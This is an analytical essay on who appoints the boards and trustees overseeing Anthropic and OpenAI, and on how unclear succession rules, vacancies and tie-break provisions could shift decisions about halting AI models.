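# Who appoints the overseers of AI companies: unclear succession and appointment rules as a weak point

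## The bodies that oversee AI companies and why appointment matters

At most large companies, shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, choose their directors differently. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a group of up to five trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the board of a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors. Ordinary shareholders do not elect the trustees or the nonprofit's board.

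Both arrangements are deliberate. When Anthropic announced its Trust in 2023, it argued that AI could do very great harm to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain with it, and that a board answerable only to investors would tend to neglect them. OpenAI's founders likewise wanted a board that could resist impatient investors. Each company ended up with an oversight body, meaning a board or group of trustees that has power over the company but was not elected by its ordinary shareholders. If these people can stop an AI company, it matters who chose them and who will choose their successors. The power to halt a model is useful only to the extent that its holders are willing to use it, and whoever appoints them has a large influence on that.

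### From an appointment to a decision about a model

Appointing power is the legal right to choose the members of a board, and usually to remove them. It is several steps away from any decision about a particular AI system. These steps are easier to trace at OpenAI because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it reorganised, sets out several of them. The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the commercial company, and those directors choose the chief executive. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when a new model is nearly ready, an internal staff group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release.

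The OpenAI Foundation also has a more direct route for overseeing the company, through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can order the company to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its members are also Foundation directors, so whoever appoints the Foundation's directors has influence through both routes.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". But Stokel-Walker, who read the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its stock market listing in November 2026, could not find a clear answer to who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

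An oversight body can influence a company even if it goes years without blocking anything. Trustees who pick a director inclined to ask for another month of testing don't need to ask for it themselves. Directors also know who can remove them and may adjust their decisions before anyone complains. Anthropic's design relies on both effects. The company said it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, but expected that being accountable to the Trust would lead directors to weigh the public benefit.

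There is a little evidence that quiet influence of this kind exists, though it comes from a power to halt models, not a power to appoint. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay of models twice, that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is Kolter's own account, and the dates and reasons are not public. If his account is right, most of the committee's effect came without a formal order.

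Anticipation only influences people who believe the body would act, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the restructuring, Tyler Whitmer worried that the committee's part-time members might lack the resolve to use their powers under commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) raised a structural problem. Nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so using the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors could require them to dismiss themselves. If their main loyalty is to the company, that power means very little. Two Foundation directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, are now not on the company's board but attend its meetings without a vote. Christiano is an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation added to its own board in September 2026.

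### The legal forms

A nonprofit corporation may earn money, but it has no shareholders to own it, elect its board or sue its directors. Some nonprofits have members who elect the board, but in many the existing directors choose new ones. Directors owe their legal duties to the organisation and its mission, and a state attorney general is the main person who can sue them for neglecting that mission.

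In a trust, the trustees hold property and must use it for someone else's benefit, ordinarily that of a named beneficiary who can sue if they misbehave. A purpose trust has a stated purpose but no such beneficiary, so someone else has to enforce it. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic's Trust, allows the founding document to name enforcers. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who designed the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the enforcers are the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The general public, for whose long-term benefit Anthropic says it develops AI, is not among them. The Trust's property is a special Class T share, which carries no economic rights and exists so that the trustees can elect directors.

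A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Both Anthropic and OpenAI Group take this form, which does not change who elects the directors. Anthropic said it added the Trust because the form permits directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public.

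In a foundation-controlled company, a foundation or charitable trust holds the votes that elect the board, even if it does not own most of the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the reorganisation closed in October 2025, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation still appoints every director because it alone holds a special class of stock with that right. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) made this sole power of appointment a condition of not opposing the reorganisation.

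### Four ways to fill a seat

Under company law, shareholders elect the board by default. They vote in proportion to their shares, so a large holder can outvote thousands of small ones. Shareholders can also remove directors and sue them, and Anthropic observed in 2023 that all these mechanisms push a board to put investors' financial interests first. Investors would call that the purpose of the system, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants a board that would give up revenue to hold back a dangerous model.

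A body is self-perpetuating when its sitting members choose new ones. Morley and colleagues compare Anthropic's trustees in this respect to the directors of a hospital. This method keeps investors from voting in their own candidates and lets members who care about a mission pick successors who care about it too. But if the first members are timid, or too friendly with the managers they oversee, they can just as easily pick successors like themselves, and there is no outside vote to correct this. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from late 2023, described the board of OpenAI's nonprofit as "answerable only to itself".

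An outside party, such as a parent organisation, a government minister or a court, can also appoint overseers. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust after a year-long search. An outside appointer can repair a board that has gone wrong from within. But someone chose the appointer too, so the same question applies to how that choice was made. In the case of the first trustees, the appointer was the board of the company they were to help oversee.

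Finally, a seat may belong to whoever holds some other office. The Chief Justice and the Vice President of the United States sit on the governing board of the Smithsonian Institution because of their offices. Nobody has to search for a candidate, and board members cannot give the seat to a friend. But the officeholder may have been chosen for reasons unrelated to the board's work, and may have little time for it. For an AI company, the choice of office would matter a great deal, because the head of a national science academy and a serving cabinet minister would bring very different pressures to the board.

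### Who elects whom in December 2026

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Trust elects four of the directors, and its trustees elect new trustees. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes in those elections. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds that share, so the co-founders can decide all three seats if they agree.

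At OpenAI, the Foundation's board appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them. Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's board appears to fill its own seats. *Non-profit motives* reported in 2023 that the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members, and the Foundation mentioned no outside appointer when it announced Christiano's arrival.

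Both chains thus seem to end in a small group whose members choose one another, and much depends on their selection rules.

### Secret, vague and discretionary rules

When critics call such rules unclear, as they often do, they can mean that a rule is secret, that it is public but so vague that people can honestly disagree about what it requires, or that it is public and clear but leaves the people who apply it free to do almost anything.

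Suppose a council of five can halt any model that an AI company builds. One member retires, and the remaining four must choose a replacement. They are already split two against two over whether to halt a model due for release next month, so the new member will decide the matter.

Suppose an AI company's oversight council works under an agreement that nobody outside has seen, and one clause lets the company's chief executive strike out candidates. He strikes out two, and the third joins the council and votes for release. The clause is precise and everyone follows it, but outsiders see only an ordinary appointment and a vote of three to two. They cannot learn that the chief executive influenced the result. Publishing the agreement would solve this. In early October 2026, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had any such clause. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's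 corporate structure* that the trust agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The writer had not seen the voting agreement and was guessing at its contents, and outsiders can do little more than guess while such documents are secret. At OpenAI, the 2024 board resolution that sets out the safety committee's powers was also unpublished, and Not For Private Gain was still asking for its release in September 2026.

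Suppose the council publishes its rule, under which members choose a successor "in consultation with the company". The four members telephone the chief executive, hear his objections, and appoint their candidate anyway by three votes to one. She then casts the deciding vote to halt the model. The company replies that a telephone call is not consultation, so her appointment was void and the vote was a tie. Both readings are reasonable, and the dispute has arisen when the decision to halt the model depends on it. The council needed to define "consultation" or name someone who could settle the dispute. More publicity would not help, because everyone has already read the rule.

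Anthropic has said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Morley and colleagues add that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, which seems to require the trustees to listen but not to obey. Their summary does not specify how early the trustees must consult or what happens if they don't.

In the last version, the published rule lets the remaining members choose any adult by majority vote. Three of the four choose an old colleague of the chair. She votes to halt the model, and the halt stands. Critics can say that the choice was cosy or that she knows little about AI, but they cannot dispute that she is a member. To limit this discretion, the council would have to adopt criteria for candidates or let an outsider confirm its choices, and either step would give someone new a way to block a candidate the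 company dislikes. Independence therefore requires some discretion, which is less clearly a defect than secrecy or vagueness.

Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company, which rules out many people. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. The same rule would have allowed four quite different people to hold those seats. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that picking five people for the job is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

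## Boards and trusts that choose their own successors: Anthropic's trust

On the public evidence, Anthropic's Trust is fully self-perpetuating, meaning that its sitting members choose new members without needing anyone else's approval. A body can still fit this definition if other people suggest names, give opinions or hear about a choice in advance. It would not fit if an outsider could veto a choice or wrote the shortlist from which the members had to choose, because the outsider could then keep out someone the members wanted. The first members are always an exception, since someone else has to appoint them.

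### The first five trustees

The Trust goes back to 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to test the legal design and look for suitable people. In a year-long search, Anthropic's board interviewed candidates for strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and how AI is likely to develop.

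The founders helped choose the trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. It may well do both. Someone who shares the founders' fears about AI will probably take the mission seriously, but may find it hard to conclude that the founders are making a dangerous mistake.

The board's direct influence faded quickly. By October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only one of the first five trustees still serving, and the trustees themselves had chosen the three others in office. The board's indirect influence will last longer, because the people Anthropic chose then chose their own successors.

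### How a new trustee joins

Anthropic did not explain in its announcements who had suggested three of the four trustees who have joined since 2023. Once names have been suggested, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive, and candidates may meet the executives too. When Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in 2025, Anthropic quoted him on his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team". Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board. The conversations gave the company's two most senior executives a chance to form a view of Fontaine. The conversations need not have been a test, since any careful candidate would want to meet the people he is going to oversee.

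In 2023 Anthropic wrote only that trustees would elect new trustees. Zinner (2026) gives more detail in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the company's final prospectus. According to Zinner, a majority of the existing trustees appoints new ones after giving advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. These details come from Zinner's summary, and the trust agreement may contain other selection rules, as loops pointed out before the IPO.

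If Zinner is right about the majority vote, a single trustee cannot block a candidate. With four trustees in office, three have to agree. Requiring unanimity would let a lone dissenter stop colleagues from packing the Trust, but it would also let one trustee keep a seat empty indefinitely.

The one-year term could let a majority of trustees push out those who disagree with them. Morley and colleagues explain that the term is short so that trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. But if five trustees split three to two over whether to replace a director who wants to release a risky model, the two dissenters' terms will run out within a year. If renewals also need a majority, the other three can let the dissenters go and elect two people who agree with them. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered fourteen-year terms to prevent this kind of quick turnover. Anthropic's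 trustees have no such protection from one another, though the company has planned something similar for its directors, most of whom the trustees elect. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the co-founders have gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once used to slow down hostile takeovers.

So far there is no sign that a majority has used annual terms in this way. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, two of the first five trustees, served from 2023 until January 2026, so their colleagues must have renewed them at least twice. Anthropic announced that they had "concluded their terms", and both praised the company's leadership as they left, which suggests they were not forced out. Because there is no term limit, Shah can remain a trustee for as long as his colleagues want him. This keeps the trustee with the longest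 experience of Anthropic, who also has the longest working relationship with its executives.

### Notice, and the president's seat on the committee

A nominating committee is the group of directors that proposes candidates for a company's board. Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic listed its shares, normally requires independent directors to do this work, so that executives do not pick their own supervisors. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or organisation holds more than half of the votes for directors. That holder can elect whomever it likes, so requiring an independent committee would achieve less.

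Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) confirms that it counts as a controlled company. According to KSL, this is because of the Trust's power over the board, and Anthropic is using the exemption that comes with this status to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Anthropic created the Trust so that its directors would answer to someone other than investors, but the Trust's votes now allow the company's president to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance.

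Advance notice lets the committee object in private, suggest someone else, or pass on information that the trustees lack, such as a candidate's ties to a competitor, but it does not give the committee a vote. The committee's influence depends heavily on the length of the notice. A day leaves time for a telephone call, while three months would be long enough to lobby an undecided trustee or press for the appointment to be delayed until after a contested decision about a model.

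Amodei's seat on the committee probably matters less for the choice of trustees than it appears to. The trustees have to consult the directors about appointments, and she is already a director, so she would hear about candidates even if she left the committee. The exemption may matter more for the committee's usual job of proposing directors, where she, as the company's president, can help choose candidates for the board that is supposed to supervise her.

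### From AI safety to economics and physics

Nine people had served as trustees by November 2026.

| Trustee | Joined | Position at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organisation |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity |
| Neil Buddy Shah | 2023 | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
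| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed effective altruism projects |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and former California Supreme Court justice |
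| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Fellow of the Brookings Institution and former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Professor of physics and astronomy at Harvard |

Three of the first five trustees came from philanthropy, including Robinson, whose organisation belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Christiano was a safety researcher. Matheny brought security expertise, so that subject was represented from the start. The four people the trustees have added since come from national security, law, economics and physics, and none of them made a career in AI safety.

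The Trust has arguably lost the expertise it most needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also expects it to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, which would make the gap more serious. Anthropic's own description of the Trust supports him. In 2023 the company listed the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and in its October 2026 filing it named the same four as the expertise it intends the Trust to have. Of the trustees in office that month, Shah fits social enterprise, Fontaine national security and Bernanke public policy. Stubbs is an eminent scientist who has advised Harvard on generative AI, but that is quite different from studying how a model might deceive the people testing it. Christiano has studied such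 questions for years, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The gap seems to extend to the directors the Trust elects. KSL reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, neither of whom is an AI researcher.

The other reading is that the Trust's membership has broadened because its job has. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that AI was reshaping economies and the balance of power between countries, and that the Trust needed people who understood this. Anthropic likewise expected Bernanke to help with its research on how AI is changing the economy. Trustees mostly choose directors and give advice, so judging people well may be more useful than knowing how to test a model. Some of the newer people also have relevant experience from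 outside AI. Anthropic pointed out that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies routinely hold back profitable products until the evidence on safety is in.

Both readings have merit. To halt a dangerous model, the people in charge must recognize the danger and be willing to act against commercial pressure. A former central banker has practice making unpopular decisions. But trustees who cannot assess a safety claim must rely on someone who can, and the most readily available experts work for Anthropic. The Trust still had an empty seat when the company filed its final prospectus in November, and it could address this problem without giving up its breadth by offering that seat to a safety researcher.

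### A trustee who joined the company

Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment to the Trust on 21 January. He was due to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University. On 4 August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer instead. According to Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, he left the Trust to take the job and reports to Daniela Amodei. Amodei chairs Anthropic's board, and the Trust elects most of its members.

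Anthropic had legitimate reasons to choose Cuéllar. It wanted someone to lead its work on policy and its relations with governments, which were bad. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company's technology in a dispute over military uses, and the Trump administration had temporarily barred it from selling its best models to foreigners. Cuéllar was an obvious candidate because he had served in three presidential administrations and had co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to report on their standards and on incidents. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he was lenient with Anthropic while he was a trustee.

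Trustees have less reason to please Anthropic's managers because they cannot hold a financial stake in the company and are paid only for their time and service. The prospect of an executive job restores some of that reason, because a trustee who wants one has to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. Knowing that a colleague was offered such a job is enough to create this incentive, even if no other trustee receives an offer.

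When the Trust appointed Bernanke in July, its sitting members were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, so two votes would have been enough under a majority rule. If Cuéllar was already discussing his new job, a future Anthropic executive was helping to choose one of the company's overseers. Dastin did not report when the discussions began, and Anthropic declined to make Cuéllar available for an interview, so it is unclear whether they had started by then.

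Some professions handle this with a waiting period. In the United States, an accounting firm generally cannot audit a company if a member of its audit team took a top finance job there within the past year. Cuéllar moved straight from the Trust to the company, so either Anthropic has no waiting period for trustees or someone waived it.

A one-year wait would have kept Cuéllar out of the post until August 2027. Anthropic needed someone sooner and would probably have hired another person, and Cuéllar might have stayed on the Trust. The larger benefit is that other trustees would have much less reason to keep management happy if a job at the company were at least a year away and might go to someone else in the meantime.

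However, a waiting period would not have settled the question about Bernanke's appointment, because a trustee can discuss a job that starts later as easily as one that starts immediately. To settle it, the Trust would need a rule requiring trustees to disclose job discussions as soon as they begin and to abstain from votes until the discussions end. In July, that rule could have left two people to choose the new trustee.

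Waiting periods also have drawbacks. They deter mid-career candidates and favour people like Bernanke, who was 72 and unlikely to be looking for his next employer, and Anthropic would lose the occasional good hire. But the Trust has only five seats, so a one-year rule would put at most a handful of people off limits to the company's recruiters at any time. These drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of removing an obvious reason to doubt the trustees' independence.

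### Should members choose their own successors?

The main argument for letting a body choose its own successors is that this keeps it true to its purpose and out of investors' hands. That matters more now that Anthropic is a public company with investors who will want a return. Zinner puts the money raised in the November offering and a private sale alongside it at about $107 billion, before the underwriters bought extra shares.

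Yet trustees need not choose their own successors to be insulated from investors. A court or a national academy of sciences could appoint them, and investors would have no more say than they do now. Anthropic's share structure also limits investors' influence. Amazon and Google owned roughly 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock after the listing, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

Letting trustees choose their own successors protects a trust from control by an outside appointer. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models shows why a company might want that protection. If a government official had filled the Trust's seats, the administration could have used the next vacancy to install someone who wanted to drop those limits. A court or an academy would be harder to pressure if it made the appointments, but a government could still have some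 influence over either.

Judged by professional background, the Trust's record does not support the worry that members will pick people like themselves. Health charity executives and their colleagues appointed a judge, an economist and an astrophysicist.

The trustees' careers and connections show clearer resemblances. Almost all nine had led prominent American organisations, and three of them ran think tanks. Two, Stubbs and Cuéllar, had close ties to Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), Stubbs had helped to secure access to Anthropic's Claude and other leading models for part of the university, and the professor who succeeded Stubbs as its AI adviser had spent the previous year working with Anthropic. Cuéllar has belonged to Harvard's highest governing body since 2019. This is weak evidence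 of anything improper. Cuéllar had left the Trust more than two months before it announced Stubbs's appointment, and Stubbs, a scientist who uses AI every day, has useful experience. But a Trust that recruits from circles where Anthropic is already well known and well liked is less likely to find someone who starts out sceptical of the company.

The Trust's annual terms help when one trustee has become too comfortable, because they give the others a regular chance to drop that person. They do little about a blind spot that all the trustees share, because the trustees evaluate one another.

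Anthropic's executives could also shape the choice of trustees without a veto, by suggesting most of the candidates. Being a trustee is not a full-time job. Shah runs a global health organisation and Fontaine runs a think tank, so neither is likely to have weeks to spare for a search. Anthropic has recruiters, and its staff know almost everyone in the field, so the easiest candidate to find will often be one an executive has mentioned.

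Under their agreement with Anthropic, as Morley and colleagues describe it, the trustees can request any resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, which could include money for their own search firm. Anthropic may refuse if the expense is clearly unreasonable, but that would be hard to argue about a recruiter's fee after a stock market listing of that size. The trustees would still have to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment, but they would start with their own list of candidates.

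## Vacancies and shrinking bodies

When a member leaves a self-perpetuating body, the seat stays empty until the remaining members agree on a successor. The body shrinks when unfilled vacancies leave it below its authorised number. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "an independent body of five financially disinterested members", but the Trust has had five members for only about three months since 2023. An empty seat changes how many people have to agree before the body can act, and it can change which side wins.

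### How an empty seat shifts power

Suppose five trustees are choosing a company director. Three want a former safety regulator and two want a software executive who gets on well with the company's managers, so the regulator would win. But if two of the regulator's supporters resign before the vote, one to join the government and the other to run a university, the executive wins by two votes to one. No trustee has changed their mind, and nobody has overruled the trustees.

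If a majority means more than half of the members in office, vacancies can reduce the number of votes needed for a decision. A body of five needs three votes, and so does a body of four, where decisions are harder to reach because a two-two split blocks them. Once only three members remain, two votes are enough.

A body can avoid this by measuring the majority against its authorised number, so that a five-seat body always needs three votes. But if only three members remain, each has a veto, and if only two remain, the body cannot decide anything. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval for certain matters from either the investors' director or 61% of the board. The percentage applied to directors "then serving", so the number of votes needed fell from five on a full board of seven to four on a board of six.

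A quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. Under Delaware company law, it is a majority of all board seats, including empty ones, unless the company's own rules set a different number. A majority of the directors present can then decide, so if only three members of a full five-person board attend, two votes can be enough.

A quorum prevents one or two remaining members from acting for the whole body. But suppose a five-seat council has a quorum of three and only three members left. A member who expects to lose a vote two to one can skip the meeting, and the other two cannot hold a valid one without them.

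Trust law is generally less strict about vacancies. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted but Delaware has not, lets the remaining trustees act while a seat is empty and does not require them to fill it. A trust's founding document can set stricter rules. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the provisions governing Anthropic's Trust were still undisclosed four weeks before the company's listing. Zinner's later account of the final prospectus refers to a majority of the existing trustees, which suggests that empty seats do not count when the trustees choose a new trustee. The same rule probably applies when they elect a company director, though that is an inference.

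### The Trust's numbers since 2023

On that assumption, the number of trustees needed for a decision has moved between three and two several times.

| Date | Change | Trustees in office | Votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first five trustees | 5 | 3 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 3 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins | 4 | 3 |
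| January 2026 | Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 2 |
| July 2026 | Bernanke joins | 4 | 3 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 | 2 |
| October 2026 | Stubbs joins | 4 | 3 |

The dates of the first two departures come from *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic announced the three changes of January 2026 together, and these two departures and one appointment left the Trust one member smaller. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) dates Bernanke's appointment to 9 July. Kahn reported that Stubbs, who joined on 21 October, was filling one of two open seats. Most of these are announcement dates, and some of the changes may have taken effect a little earlier.

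The Trust had three members for about 22 of the 38 months between its announcement and early December 2026. At least one seat has been empty since December 2023.

The Trust made some of its most important decisions while it had vacancies. In February 2026 Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board*, 2026). Anthropic did not say who had elected him, but loops concluded by elimination that the Trust must have. On 14 April the Trust added Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar were the only trustees at the time. If a simple majority was enough, any two of them could have chosen Narasimhan and so given the Trust's appointees control of the board, while a full Trust would have needed three votes.

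The same was true of every director the Trust had elected by then. Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025, shortly before Fontaine became a trustee. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees when both appointments were made. Shah was therefore the only person who helped choose all four directors, and each time he needed the support of only one colleague.

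There is no public evidence that the trustees disagreed about any of these choices, and a unanimous Trust of five might have picked the same people. Three people can work together more easily than five, and the Trust evidently managed to do its main job while short of members. But in a Trust of five, two trustees who agreed would have had to persuade a third. One trustee's outside interests also matter more in a group of three, because if one has to abstain over a conflict of interest, the other two must agree for the Trust to act.

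### Three against three on Anthropic's board

The Trust's majority on the board lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi).

A tied vote normally fails, so the outcome of a three-three split depends on what the directors are voting on. Suppose the Trust's three directors want to delay a model and the other three want to release it. The tie blocks the release if the company needs the board's approval, but the release goes ahead if delaying it requires a board resolution.

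Anthropic's charter instead gave the chief executive an extra vote to break a board tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Under that rule, the release wins four to three whatever the wording of the motion. Before Kreps left, the Trust's directors could have won the same vote four to three. The rule was in the March 2025 charter, and loops described it as still in force in October 2026, so it probably applied throughout the summer.

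The exception for conflicts of interest would presumably cover a vote on dismissing Dario Amodei, so he would have no extra vote. But if he could still cast his ordinary vote, a three-three tie would leave him in his job. On a full board, the Trust's four directors could have dismissed him on their own, unless another agreement required more votes. After May, they needed help from a director elected by shareholders.

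This arithmetic holds only if directors vote in line with whoever elected them, and they need not. Razavi might favour a delay that Hastings opposes. No public account describes a tied vote at Anthropic. The trustees could have ended the problem at any time by electing a fourth director, but they had not done so by 7 October, almost five months after the resignation, when loops urged them to "get on filling that vacant seat".

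For most of August, September and October, three trustees with other jobs had to find two new trustees and a company director. A shortage of trustees can prolong a shortage of directors because fewer people are available to search.

It is unclear whether the seat was still empty when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. KSL's report on the October prospectus named Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no fourth director from the Trust. This is only weak evidence that the seat was empty, because the report did not set out to list the whole board. It is also unclear whether the tie rule survived. KSL's account of the new structure does not discuss ties, and loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the listing.

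These details affect how much reassurance to take from Anthropic's statement in the prospectus that the Trust's directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. Four of seven seats are a majority of the authorised number even if one of the four is empty. The voting directors would then be split three to three, and if the tie rule remains, the chief executive would have the deciding vote.

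### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board began 2023 with nine members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other six did not, so outsiders had a majority.

All three directors who left that year were outsiders. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped down in March because his investments in other AI companies could conflict with his role. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, also left in March, the month Musk incorporated a rival AI company. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer while running for president. The departures left three insiders and three outsiders on the board. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy.

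That November, The New York Times reported that the directors had vetted four candidates for one of the seats and could not agree on any of them. According to its sources, the stalemate deepened the division between Altman and Brockman and other members of the board. *Non-profit motives* described bylaws under which a majority of directors, four on a board of six, could add a member. If the insiders and the outsiders each backed their own candidate, neither group could fill the seat.

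When a vacancy leaves a board evenly split, the split tends to last because the seat becomes harder to fill. The next director would break the tie, so each side has strong reasons to reject anyone who seems likely to join the other. It is not public whether the OpenAI directors divided in exactly this way over each candidate, but they had an incentive to do so once the two sides were equal in number.

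The outsiders nearly lost another seat. In the weeks before the dismissal, Altman objected to a research paper Toner had co-written because he thought it criticised OpenAI. The Times reported that senior leaders discussed whether to remove her. Without Toner, the board would have had three insiders and two outsiders, and the original outside majority would have become a minority in less than a year without any change to the rules for electing the board.

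Empty seats can also weaken management's position, because a smaller board needs fewer votes to remove a chief executive. The board had six members on 17 November, so the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were a majority. In January, when it had nine members, they would have needed a fifth vote. It is impossible to know whether Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd, who left in between, would have supplied that vote or persuaded the others to wait.

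### Why seats stay empty

Most of the known reasons for these vacancies are innocent. Matheny left the Trust to avoid conflicts with policy work at RAND, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Kreps may also have had a conflict of interest, but this is only a guess by loops.

Conflicts of interest will probably keep causing vacancies among the overseers of AI companies, because people who understand the technology and its politics are likely to have other work in those areas. A safety researcher may advise a government that regulates the company, and a technology executive's firm may buy from it or compete with it. Strict independence rules push such people out or prevent them from joining. Looser rules would fill more seats, but some overseers would then have conflicting interests.

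Careful searches also take time, and the search for the first trustees took a year. After Matheny and Christiano had left, Anthropic said that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course", but they added no one until June 2025, when they added one person. Some suitable people will also refuse the role because trustees cannot hold a financial stake in the company.

The remaining members may also have little reason to hurry. One trustee among three has more influence than one among five, and a new colleague may upset a comfortable working relationship. The company's managers may also prefer a small group whose views they already know. None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic delayed an appointment on purpose. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a search is slow because it is difficult or because delay suits the people involved, and the effect on the vote is the same either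 way.

### Ways to keep a body at full strength

The simplest rule is a minimum number of members, below which the body cannot act. The National Labor Relations Board, a US federal agency with five seats, had only two members for 27 months from the start of 2008, and they decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that they had lacked the authority to do so, because the law required at least three members to exercise the board's powers. An AI company ordered to halt a model could make the same argument against an oversight body with too few members.

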